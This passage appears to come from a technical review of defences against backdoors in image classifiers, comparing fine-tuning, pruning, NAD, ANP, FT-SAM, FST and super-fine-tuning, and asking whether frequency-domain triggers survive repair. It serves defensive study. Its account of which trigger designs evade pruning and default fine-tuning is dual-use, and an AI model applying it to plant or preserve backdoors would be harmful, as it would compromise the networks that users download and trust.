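Here Fᵢ is the map from channel i. The result is a single map, bright where the layer as a whole responds strongly, and it discards the information about which channels were responsible. NAD scales the teacher's and student's maps to the same length and measures the distance D between them. The student's loss is then

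L = cross-entropy + λ Σ D

where the sum runs over several depths in the network, and λ sets how strongly the student has to follow the teacher.

Li and colleagues repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks by training them for ten epochs on 5% of the training data. The learning rate started at 0.1, which is high for fine-tuning. Their method reduced the average attack success rate across six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.00% for fine-pruning. Each method lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points.

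It is not obvious why this works. The defender computes both maps on clean images, so neither map shows where the trigger draws the student's attention. The strictly dormant channel in the example contributes nothing to either map and still has no gradient. NAD must therefore be acting on channels that clean images activate at least a little, or on other weights that the backdoor depends on. Li and colleagues attribute the moderate success of ordinary fine-tuning in their tests to data augmentation (random changes to the training images). For example, shifting an image leaves black edges, which may resemble a black-and-white trigger patch closely enough for the network to unlearn the trigger.

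The comparison favours NAD because Li and colleagues chose a different λ for each attack, and a real defender doesn't know the attack. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a large λ severely reduced clean accuracy, while a small one failed to remove Blended. Fine-pruning's poor result may also be specific to the test, in which the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 99.73% after fine-pruning. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.84% after the same kind of repair. Li and colleagues point out that their network had few channels in its last convolutional layer, so clean and backdoor functions probably shared them. Errors in code for fine-pruning and NAD can distort such comparisons further.

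### Looking for sensitive channels

Wu and Wang changed the criterion for pruning. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), they multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the small values of δ and ξ that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Networks with a backdoor lost accuracy more easily than one without. Most of their errors were images misclassified as the target class, although no image contained the trigger.

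For example, suppose the dormant channel's weighted inputs add up to 2 on some clean image and its bias is −2.2. The total is −0.2, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the channel causes no error during ordinary fine-tuning. If every factor can vary by up to 40%, the inputs can rise to 2.8 and the bias can shrink to −1.32. The channel then outputs 1.48 and adds 4 × 1.48, or about 5.9, to the aeroplane score, which causes a large error.

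Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights. It looks for the masks that minimise

α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron's weights are multiplied by that neuron's number, and the maximum is over the permitted perturbations. The α term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the other term rewards accuracy under the worst perturbation. All masks start at 1. For each batch, ANP takes one step towards harmful perturbations and then one step adjusting the masks to withstand them. Finally, the defender removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and sets the remaining masks back to 1.

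In the example, when the mask is 0, the inputs contribute at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This is too little to overcome a bias of −1.32, so the perturbation can no longer activate the channel.

ANP doesn't change the weights of the neurons it keeps, so it has far fewer parameters to learn than fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights. With only 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 21.3%. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 reduced it to 3.0% but lowered accuracy by 7.04 points.

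Batch normalisation cancels out equal changes to a neuron's weights and bias, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs and masks the normalisation's scale and shift instead. The benchmark's supplement omits ANP from its tests on a VGG-19 without batch normalisation because ANP's developers consider it unsuitable for such networks.

The threshold matters a great deal, and a channel that the backdoor uses may also help the network recognise the real target class. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ANP removed a BadNets backdoor and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points. A defender who checked only overall accuracy would miss this drop.

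### Fine-tuning under the worst nearby weights

FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed, also perturbs the network, but it keeps every channel and retrains them all. It combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after small changes. The objective is

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

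Here ε is a change to all the weights at once, and ρ limits its size. Dividing by |w| allows large weights to change more than small ones. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because the channels that reacted most to a trigger also tended to have the largest weights.

Each step computes the gradient twice. The first gradient gives the most harmful permitted change, approximately

ε = ρ |w|²∇L / ‖|w|∇L‖

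The defender adds this to the weights, computes the gradient again at the new point, and applies that second gradient to the original weights.

For the strictly dormant channel, the first gradient is zero, so FT-SAM does not perturb the channel's own weights. But it does perturb the earlier layers, which may change the channel's inputs enough to make it active on some clean images. If it does, the second gradient lowers the channel's weight to the "aeroplane" output when those images show something else. Whether this happens depends on the network and on ρ. Zhu and colleagues used ρ = 2 for CIFAR-10 and ρ = 8 for traffic signs, with a learning rate of 0.01.

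The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with a 5% clean set. Nearly all of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. The averages cover ten attacks.

| Repair | BadNets ASR | Blended ASR | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79 | 97.71 | 95.71 | 91.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.70 | 82.22 | 38.81 | 91.83 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.84 | 8.32 | 21.72 | 92.14 |
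| NAD | 1.96 | 55.04 | 23.69 | 91.49 |
| ANP | 3.83 | 57.38 | 30.12 | 90.80 |
| FT-SAM | 1.63 | 4.91 | 2.47 | 92.10 |

Every method almost completely removed the BadNets backdoor, so testing on that trigger alone would show little difference between them. The differences are clear on the Blended trigger. Several methods raise average accuracy because two of the backdoored networks started at only about 84.5%, which left room for improvement.

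### Moving the last layer away from its old weights

A 10% poisoning rate is convenient for experiments, but an attacker may prefer to alter fewer images. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that plain fine-tuning worked at rates of at least 10% and mostly failed at lower ones. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 99.83% after fine-tuning.

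Min and colleagues looked at the features, the values that the last layer receives and turns into class scores. In two-dimensional plots of a Blended network, triggered images formed a separate cluster when 10% of the training data was poisoned. At 1%, they mixed with real images of the target class, aeroplanes. Retraining the last layer can cut off a separate cluster, but not one that overlaps with real aeroplanes. Such plots can distort distances, so they also tested the idea directly by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones, freezing that layer and training only the layers before it. The BadNets ASR dropped to 3.18%, and accuracy fell by about three points.

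Feature shift tuning (FST) aims for the same effect at a lower cost. It also starts with a random last layer, but trains the whole network, with the loss

L = cross-entropy + α⟨v, v₀⟩, with ‖v‖ = ‖v₀‖

Here v is the new last layer and v₀ the old one. The inner product ⟨v, v₀⟩ is the sum of each new weight times the corresponding old weight. It is large when the two layers resemble each other, so minimising it makes them less alike. After each step FST rescales v to the length of v₀, because otherwise training could keep lowering the loss by making the weights ever larger.

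This does change the dormant channel's outgoing weight. The random start discards the old value of 4. With α = 0.2, the penalty then contributes a gradient of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the new weight regardless of the channel's activity, which pushes the weight down at every step. If the weight becomes negative, the trigger lowers the score for "aeroplane". The channel still detects the trigger, but the last layer no longer turns that into the attacker's label.

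On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues ran feature shift tuning (FST) for ten epochs with 2% of the training data. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with poisoning rates of 5% or below, the average attack success rate fell from 87.81% to 0.52%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. FST also worked with as few as 50 clean images.

In the same comparison, the average ASR was 7.90% after ANP and 22.09% after a simplified version of FT-SAM. Zhu and colleagues measured a much lower 2.47% for the full FT-SAM, using more clean images and heavier poisoning. NAD, ANP, FT-SAM and FST each had the lowest average ASR in the paper that introduced it, so their publication order is not a reliable ranking.

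### The methods in current research

The older methods are still standard points of comparison. In 2026, Song and colleagues used fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and two other methods in their main tests. They tested FST separately, against attacks that leave labels correct, and mentioned FT-SAM only as related work. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, NAD and pruning. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes NAD among its defences.

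Researchers also apply these methods in other fields. *TimeGuard* (2026) adapts fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to networks that forecast time series, and tunes NAD by scaling its default λ by factors from 0.1 to 1,000. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repaired networks that locate objects in images. They note that most pruning methods rely on the channels of a convolutional network and transfer poorly to transformers, a newer design.

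Abad and colleagues consider it impossible to compare a new defence with every earlier one, and want agreed baselines that every paper would have to report. They also ask researchers who tune one method's settings to put as much effort into tuning the others.

The baselines still fail against some triggers, even when the test favours them. Song and colleagues saved several versions of each repaired network, kept those with an attack success rate of at most 10%, and chose the most accurate. A real defender could not select a network this way. When the trigger was Input-Aware, which uses a different pattern for each image, fine-tuning and NAD produced no version that met the 10% limit on any of three datasets.

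Repair can also reduce the accuracy of a network that has no backdoor, and a defender who only suspects a backdoor has to accept that risk. Xu and colleagues applied three methods to CIFAR-10 networks that had never had a working backdoor and whose accuracy averaged 91.70% before repair. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, NAD by 1.15, and pruning without further training by 1.80.

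## The case that frequency triggers survive fine-tuning and pruning

Several groups that designed frequency-domain triggers tried to repair the networks they had attacked and reported that the backdoors survived. They attribute this to the trigger being faint and spread over the image. Pruning works best when a few neurons specialise in the trigger, as can happen when the trigger is a white square. A trigger that shifts each pixel by a grey level or two may need only small changes to many weights, including some that the network uses for clean images. In that case, no neuron is dormant on clean images, so pruning has no obvious target. The weights would also be close to those of a clean network, so fine-tuning on clean images would have little to correct.

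Wang and colleagues, who designed FTrojan, suggest that its trigger is too small and too dispersed to move the weights far from those of a clean network. Hammoud and Ghanem give a slightly different explanation. They think the low norm of their trigger embeds the backdoor in most of the network's weights instead of in particular neurons. Judging by the PSNR figures in their ImageNet comparison, a white patch changes an image about ten times as much as their trigger does.

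### A backdoor made of many small changes

The dormant channel described earlier added 12 points to the "aeroplane" score by itself. Suppose instead that 400 channels feed into the class scores, each with an output of 1 on clean images. The trigger raises the output of 200 channels to 1.1 and lowers that of the other 200 to 0.9. Poisoned training has increased the weight from each raised channel to "aeroplane" by 0.3 and reduced the weight from each lowered channel to "aeroplane" by 0.3.

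On a clean image these adjustments cancel out:

200 × 1 × 0.3 − 200 × 1 × 0.3 = 0

On a triggered image they don't:

200 × 1.1 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 66 − 54 = 12

The trigger has the same effect as before, but every channel is now equally active on clean images, so a defender can't use activity to choose which channels to prune first. After the defender removes 100 channels at random, the trigger still adds about 9 points, which multiplies the odds of "aeroplane" by roughly 8,100. This pruning also removes a quarter of the channels that recognise ordinary pictures, so clean accuracy may collapse before the backdoor stops working.

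Fine-tuning has a different problem. The gradient for an outgoing weight is again (p − t) × h, the error in the predicted probability of "aeroplane" times the channel's output. On a clean image, h is 1 for all 400 channels, so training on that image changes all 400 weights by the same amount. If one step lowers each weight by 0.01, the trigger loses 0.2 points through the channels it raises and gains 0.2 points through the channels it lowers, so it still adds 12 points.

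More generally, a training step on these weights with one clean image changes the trigger's contribution by

−η(p − t) Σ hᵢΔhᵢ

where η is the learning rate, hᵢ is the output of channel i on the clean image, and Δhᵢ is the amount by which the trigger changes that output. The backdoor is safe from this step whenever the sum is zero. With a dormant channel, the sum is zero because h is zero wherever Δh is not. With the 400 channels, it is zero because the positive and negative terms cancel. The step is also tiny whenever the network already classifies the clean image confidently and correctly, because p − t is then close to zero.

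In a real network, outputs vary between channels and images, so the cancellation would be imperfect. Fine-tuning would change the backdoor at a speed that depends on the learning rate and the size of the sum. It would also change the earlier layers, which would alter the values of Δh. The example shows that the argument is coherent, but only experiments can show whether real backdoors behave this way.

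### FTrojan after neural attention distillation

Wang and colleagues tried to remove FTrojan with neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains a "student" copy of the network to imitate a fine-tuned "teacher" copy. They used the NAD developers' code with its default settings, and replaced their own network with the one included in that code to make the results easier to reproduce. The table gives their results as percentages.

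| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 96.47 | 96.33 | 98.46 | 98.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12 | 78.16 | 99.80 | 99.41 |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 0.31 percentage points on traffic signs and by 0.39 on CIFAR-10, a difference of about 40 images on each test set.

The CIFAR-10 result is more informative than the traffic-sign result. On CIFAR-10, NAD lowered clean accuracy by about three points, much as it did when Li and colleagues used it successfully against other attacks. The repair evidently changed the network but hardly affected the backdoor. On traffic signs, clean accuracy changed by only 0.14 points, which could mean that the repair preserved accuracy, as a defender would hope, or that it barely altered the network.

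Wang and colleagues report no control in which a white-square backdoor went through the same procedure. If NAD had removed that backdoor but not FTrojan, the difference would have to come from the trigger or from how the network learned it. They also kept NAD's default settings, whereas Li and colleagues had tuned the main setting for each attack. Default NAD failed against FTrojan in this experiment, but a better-tuned version might have worked.

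Wang and colleagues suggest, only as a possible reason, that the backdoored weights are close to clean ones, so transferring knowledge from a clean model may not help. But the teacher in NAD is not a clean model, and if fine-tuning left the backdoor in place, the student was learning from a backdoored teacher. The paper does not report the teacher's ASR, which would have shown directly whether ordinary fine-tuning works against FTrojan.

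Closeness to a clean network is also a weak explanation on its own for why a backdoor survives. If a small change to the weights installs a backdoor, an equally small change in the opposite direction removes it. In the 400-channel example, the backdoor survives because fine-tuning on clean images never moves the weights in that direction.

They also tested the FTrojan network with ABS, a detection tool that stimulates neurons one at a time and looks for any that push all inputs towards the same label. ABS then tries to reconstruct a trigger from the suspicious neurons. The reconstructed triggers had a success rate of 0%, the same as on a clean network. Wang and colleagues think the trigger probably affects many neurons, while ABS looks for one or a few. That fits the result, but ABS would also score 0% if it found the right neurons and then failed to reconstruct a faint pattern that covers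 the whole image.

### A new classifier on a backdoored network

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) report that their attack is robust to defences, but they did not test fine-tuning or pruning, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive either. They tested a method that searches the training data for poisoned images, several image filters, a method that looks for suspicious image regions, and Neural Cleanse as a detector.

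One experiment by Yue and colleagues does involve further training, though. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Some of the automobile images carried a low- to middle-frequency trigger. The result was an encoder, which turns images into features. They then trained new classifiers on these features for CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and STL-10, another set of object photographs.

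The trigger still worked in all three. Its ASR was 92.08% on CIFAR-10, 95.57% on traffic signs and 99.68% on STL-10, compared with 9.31%, 12.6% and 2.70% for classifiers built on a clean encoder. The attacker could not control which label the trigger would produce in a new task. On STL-10 it produced "car", which matches the poisoned CIFAR-10 class, but on traffic signs it produced "speed limit 30".

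This result resembles what Gu and colleagues found when they adapted a backdoored network to Swedish traffic signs. It shows that a user who trains a new classifier on top of a downloaded encoder can inherit the backdoor, and that this can happen with triggers other than patches. However, training a new classifier is a much weaker intervention than fine-tuning the encoder.

### Pruning past the point of usefulness

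Most of the other repair experiments used pruning. Hammoud and Ghanem tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Before the repair, it had a clean accuracy of 94.38% and an ASR of 99.44%. They describe the defence as pruning the neurons least active on clean images and then fine-tuning. As they pruned more of the network, the ASR stayed high even after clean accuracy dropped significantly. A ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet gave the same result.

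Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, ran a similar test with their own attack, DUBA, which mixes fine detail from an unrelated picture into each image. They used RepVGG, a newer convolutional network, which had a clean accuracy of 91.18% on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of 99.98%. They pruned the least active neurons first, and DUBA's ASR began to fall only when they had removed almost 96% of the neurons.

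Gao and colleagues pruned networks backdoored with DUBA and with four other triggers: the white square, Blended, FIBA, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The NAD test of FTrojan had no such comparison. DUBA's ASR was the last to decline. This may be partly because DUBA uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time, so a repair may have to suppress the network's response further before the test trigger stops working. If so, part of DUBA's advantage comes from this difference in strength rather than from the frequencies it uses.

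Gao and colleagues count an attack as successful if clean accuracy falls below 50% before the attack success rate does. DUBA met this standard on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the facial-expression dataset Fer2013. The standard is much easier to meet when clean accuracy starts low. The ​traffic-sign network started at 99.41% and had to lose about 49 points to fall below 50%, while the facial-expression network started at 60.99% and had to lose only about 11.

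A low-frequency trigger gave a similar result. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to choose small changes to three low-frequency components. They poisoned 5% of the training data and pruned networks trained on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Before pruning, the ASR was at least 99.88% on all three datasets. They report that it did not fall at any pruning ratio they tried and stayed above clean accuracy. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based on DCT Injection* (2022) also reports resistance to fine-pruning, in a comparison with better-known attacks.

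At the far end of a pruning curve, a network that has lost nearly all its channels may assign almost every image to a single class. If that is the target class, the ASR is close to 100% whether or not the backdoor still exists, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 10%. Clean accuracy and ASR alone can't distinguish this from a working backdoor. Counting how often the pruned network assigns clean images to the target class would be a useful check.

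The results are more convincing at moderate levels of pruning, where the network still works. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by about four points. A defender who stopped at a similar point in the experiments by Hammoud and Ghanem, Gao and colleagues, or Qiao and colleagues would have left the backdoor working, and further pruning would have made the network useless for its ordinary task.

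### Pruning alone is half of fine-pruning

Both Gao and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues call their test fine-pruning, but they describe only the pruning step. Without the fine-tuning that should follow, a test can make a backdoor look far more resistant to fine-pruning than it is. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the Blended trigger had an ASR above 99% after pruning alone, but only 8.32% after pruning and fine-tuning.

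Blended also covers the whole image, so pruning may likewise leave the DUBA or low-frequency backdoor intact but disturb the network enough for fine-tuning to remove it. Neither paper rules this out.

Hammoud and Ghanem include fine-tuning in their description, which makes theirs the most relevant of the pruning experiments. However, they present the result as a curve and don't report an ASR for a network that a defender might keep, so the result is hard to compare with the 8.32% for Blended.

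### Shared channels or scattered ones

A backdoor can survive pruning without being spread through the network. Pruning by activity removes channels that clean images seldom use, so a surviving backdoor must rely at least partly on channels that clean images do use, but these could be few or many. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can train even an ordinary patch backdoor into such channels. Surviving pruning therefore doesn't show that a trigger spread across the image is also spread across the weights.

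A trigger that is faint in the image can still produce a strong signal inside the network. FTrojan changes pixels only slightly, yet it determined the predicted class of almost every triggered CIFAR-10 image. Between the pixels and the class scores, the network must amplify this small signal enough to outweigh the rest of the image. It could do this through slight changes in hundreds of channels, or through a few channels that add up the faint pattern from across the image.

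The low norm that Hammoud and Ghanem cite can't be a general explanation, because some frequency-domain triggers are not small. FIBA changes an image more than a white patch does. The trigger used by Yue and colleagues has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.11 decibels on CIFAR-10, so it changes an image about as much as a patch does. If backdoors with these triggers also survive repair, something other than low norm must explain it.

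Qiao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction, and found that their trigger did not draw the network towards any unusual region. They attribute this to the trigger's low frequencies, which also carry the main content of the image. The same reasoning could apply to pruning, since a defender could not remove the channels that respond to those frequencies without damaging normal recognition. But this would mean only that the trigger and normal recognition share channels, and those channels could still be few.

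Wang and colleagues, and Hammoud and Ghanem, also found normal-looking Grad-CAM maps for triggered images. NAD compares attention maps, but it computes them only on clean images, so it would not detect an unusual response to the trigger even if there were one. The normal-looking maps therefore do not explain NAD's failure.

Hammoud and Ghanem came closest to measuring the network itself when they repeated their single-wave test on backdoored networks and mapped the sensitivity to each frequency. The map for a network with their backdoor looked much like the map for a clean network, while the white square and Blended produced larger changes. This supports the idea that their backdoor disturbs the network only mildly. However, the similarity is partly due to the trigger's design, because they had placed it at frequencies to which a clean network was already sensitive. When they used the least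 sensitive frequencies instead, the network's sensitivity increased sharply. The maps also describe only the network's behaviour, and two networks with quite different weights can behave alike.

None of these experiments directly tests the explanation about weights. A direct test would compare the weights of a backdoored network with those of a matching clean network, or count the channels that the backdoor depends on.

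### What a defender could conclude

All of these results come from people who were presenting an attack and had an interest in showing that it survived. Each group tested only one kind of repair. People who introduce new repair methods have the opposite bias.

The experiments also give one figure or curve per setting, without showing how much the results vary between training runs. This matters less than usual because another random seed might move an ASR of 99.41% by a few points but is unlikely to make the repair remove FTrojan's backdoor. Different repair settings could plausibly do so, and the experiments cover very few of them.

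The results are still a serious warning for anyone who has downloaded a network. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious reason to change the default settings, and default NAD left FTrojan with an ASR above 98% on both datasets. On traffic signs, clean accuracy stayed almost the same, so nothing the defender could measure would have revealed the failure. Pruning would have been no safer, because the backdoors still worked at the point where a sensible defender would have stopped pruning.

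There is much less evidence on fine-tuning than on pruning. Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning only as part of NAD, and Hammoud and Ghanem tested it only in combination with pruning. Neither group reports what happens when a defender simply fine-tunes the whole network on clean images, or does so at a higher learning rate.

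## The case that strong enough fine-tuning removes them

Other researchers argue that backdoors survive fine-tuning because defenders use too low a learning rate, which leaves the network close to the attacker's weights, where the trigger still works. On this view, changing the weights more would remove any backdoor, including one whose trigger is hidden in an image's frequencies. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) make this case most directly in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They fine-tuned whole networks at learning rates up to 300 times the one used in training, and tested five triggers, including LF, the smooth low-frequency trigger of Zeng and colleagues.

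### Why a larger push might work

A high learning rate changes the weights in large steps, which damage much of what the network has learned, including its response to the trigger. Further training on clean images then teaches the network to classify them correctly again, but it doesn't restore the trigger response because no clean image teaches it. At a low learning rate, fine-tuning does little damage, because the network already classifies the clean images well and its weights barely move.

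Large steps could also damage the backdoor spread over 400 channels. It survived only because the effects of fine-tuning on it cancelled exactly, and rough changes to the earlier layers would stop them from cancelling.

Measurements by Wu and colleagues fit this view. They estimated how sharply a backdoored network's loss on triggered images rises as its weights move away from their trained values. For LF and for SIG, the striped trigger, the loss was even flatter on triggered images than on clean ones, so a small change to the weights should leave the backdoor working. The loss rose very sharply for the BadNets patch, which plain fine-tuning usually removes easily. One exception is SSBA, which hides a short string of text in each image. Its loss also rose very sharply, but it still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.79% after fine-tuning in the benchmark's tests.

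A high learning rate also speeds up weight decay, but decay is still too slow to be the main cause of the backdoor's removal. One epoch on all of CIFAR-10 takes about 196 steps. Over those steps, at a learning rate of 0.1 and with the benchmark's weight decay and momentum, decay alone would reduce the dormant channel's contribution to the "aeroplane" score from 12 points to about 9.9, which still multiplies the odds of "aeroplane" by about 19,000. Sha and colleagues report that the backdoor disappeared within one epoch at this rate, so the gradient updates must cause most of the removal.

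### Super-fine-tuning

A constantly high learning rate also lowers clean accuracy. Sha and colleagues therefore proposed super-fine-tuning, which swings the rate between a low base and a high peak. During each rise, the learning rate at step s is

η(s) = η_base + (η_max − η_base) × s/S

where S is the number of steps in the rise. The rate then drops back to the base and the cycle repeats. The time near the peak is supposed to make the network forget the trigger, and the time near the base to preserve its accuracy. After about ten epochs the defender switches to a much lower peak for the remaining epochs, which is meant to limit overfitting.

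They set the base learning rate to 0.0003, the first peak to 0.1 and the second to 0.001. The idea came from earlier work on "super-convergence", which found that regular changes in the learning rate can make ordinary training much faster.

Sha and colleagues' main experiment used a PreAct-ResNet18 and five attacks (BadNets, Blended, LF, Input-Aware and WaNet), each with a poisoning rate of 10%. Plain fine-tuning worked badly. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of Blended was still 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning reduced it from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy of 93.7%. Sha and colleagues describe 8.1% as in line with the predictions for clean images. Super-fine-tuning also reduced the ASR of BadNets from 95.4% to 6.9%.

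They show the results for LF only in graphs, without exact numbers. They report that super-fine-tuning greatly reduced the ASR of all five attacks, while clean accuracy stayed high and in most cases did not drop even after the first epoch.

The contrast with plain fine-tuning may be partly due to a weak baseline. Sha and colleagues say their plain fine-tuning used the same learning rate as the original training, which they give as 0.001. Elsewhere they describe 0.001 as higher than the training rate, and report that at 0.001 networks gradually stopped responding to their triggers over 100 epochs. The plain fine-tuning that failed may therefore have run at 0.0001. Both rates are low, and plain fine-tuning at 0.02 worked much better in Wu and Wang's tests of adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), although it reduced clean accuracy by about seven points.

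The amount of clean data matters more. In the main experiment, the defender fine-tuned on a clean version of the entire training set, 20 times the usual allowance of 5%. A defender with that much clean data could train a new network without a backdoor instead of repairing the old one. Super-fine-tuning still uses much less compute. It took 0.089 GPU hours, while 200 epochs of ordinary training would take about 1.2, judging by the time Sha and colleagues report for 100 epochs of plain fine-tuning. But the result shows that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor when the defender has clean versions of all the training data, which most defenders do not.

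Super-fine-tuning also reduced a privacy risk in the BadNets network. Fine-tuning on the full training set might make a network memorise its training images, so Sha and colleagues ran an attack that guesses whether a given image was in the training data. The attack's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 56.9% after super-fine-tuning.

### Networks that the user adapts anyway

Sha and colleagues also tested two situations where the user has to fine-tune the network for a new task anyway, so any repair requires no extra training.

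In one scenario, the user downloads a classifier trained on one set of images, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes the whole network on another set. The researchers planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-100 and adapted them to CIFAR-10 and to German traffic signs. Plain fine-tuning weakened most of the backdoors. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% within three epochs, and they report that it also removed the other four backdoors, including LF.

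In the other, the user downloads an encoder and builds a classifier on top. Yue and colleagues found that their frequency trigger survived when the user trained only the new classifier. Sha and colleagues used BadEncoder, an attack designed for encoders, to compare training the classifier alone with training the whole network. With an encoder from CIFAR-10 and a new task on STL-10, the ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier and 12.7% after one epoch of training the whole network, at a learning rate of only 0.0003. BadEncoder is not a frequency attack, but the comparison makes it plausible that Yue and colleagues' backdoor survived because the user left the encoder unchanged.

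### Less data and a higher peak

Sha and colleagues then gave the defender less data. Super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of Blended to 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but the ASR stayed at 95.4% with 10%, or 5,000 images. Blended and LF were the hardest attacks to remove.

Raising the first peak from 0.1 to 0.3 solved the problem in almost all cases. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate of Blended fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak also reduced accuracy, for example from 91.9% to 88.1% for the CIFAR-10 network with the Blended backdoor. Sha and colleagues recommend a peak of 0.1 for defenders with plenty of data and a higher one, such as 0.3, for those with little.

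This is good evidence that the peak learning rate matters, because the network, the trigger and the clean images stayed the same. It is less clear why 10% of the data was too little at the lower peak, since a smaller clean set means fewer training steps as well as fewer different images. With batches of 256, ten epochs take about 1,960 steps on the full set and about 200 on a tenth of it.

The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed. Sha and colleagues set its "number of iterations" to 500 without saying exactly what this counts. If it is the length of one rise, or of one rise and fall, then ten epochs on the smaller set end before the learning rate peaks. A defender with 5,000 images might then succeed at a peak of 0.1 by training for longer.

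They did not test a clean set of 5%, the standard allowance in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, or the few dozen to few hundred images that some other repair methods work with. A smaller clean set makes it harder to recover any accuracy lost to the high learning rate.

### LF in a public benchmark

Wu and colleagues' benchmark gives the following results for LF on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a clean set of 5%. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. Neural Cleanse, which is a repair method here as well as a detector, reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the network to give the correct label when that trigger is present.

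| Network | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.19 / 99.28 | 92.37 / 78.44 | 92.90 / 98.97 | 92.37 / 47.83 | 85.15 / 0.60 | 91.62 / 1.41 |
| VGG19 | 88.94 / 93.93 | 87.88 / 62.84 | 88.98 / 91.80 | 87.85 / 59.38 | Not tested | 85.35 / 9.99 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.32 / 91.70 | 83.07 / 62.07 | 83.93 / 92.04 | 82.51 / 62.29 | 78.50 / 6.73 | 81.11 / 10.73 |
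| EfficientNet-B3 | 56.95 / 80.06 | 53.91 / 26.43 | 56.71 / 64.11 | 55.09 / 34.42 | 53.01 / 67.98 | 52.09 / 16.62 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 82.73 / 96.63 | 77.92 / 24.54 | 82.22 / 0.60 | 78.98 / 10.08 | 75.45 / 5.44 | 82.73 / 96.63 |

The heading above the published table gives the poisoning rate as 1%. This is probably a mistake, because the unrepaired BadNets and Blended networks have exactly the accuracy and ASR that the benchmark's supplement lists for a 10% rate.

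With an ASR of 10% as the limit for counting a backdoor as removed, neither plain fine-tuning nor neural attention distillation (NAD) removed the LF backdoor from any of the five networks, though NAD came very close on MobileNetV3. ANP removed it from three of the four networks on which Wu and colleagues tried it. On PreAct-ResNet18, removing it lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

The fine-tuning column gives some support to the idea that defenders tune too gently. LF weakened most in the networks that lost the most clean accuracy. After fine-tuning, PreAct-ResNet18 had lost 0.82 points and still had an ASR of 78.44%, while MobileNetV3 had lost 4.81 points and had an ASR of 24.54%. The other three networks fall in order between them. A loss of accuracy is a rough sign that the weights moved a long way, but these are only five networks, and they differ in many other ways.

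Fine-pruning's poor results are weak evidence that LF is especially hard to remove, because fine-pruning did almost as badly against the white-square BadNets patch. The patch still had an ASR of 57.13% on PreAct-ResNet18 and over 87% on VGG19, DenseNet and MobileNetV3. Plain fine-tuning is a fairer test. On PreAct-ResNet18, it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.48% but that of LF only to 78.44%, so LF is harder to remove than a patch. Blended, which also covers the whole image but was not designed around frequencies, was harder still to remove, with an ASR of 96.11% after the same fine-tuning.

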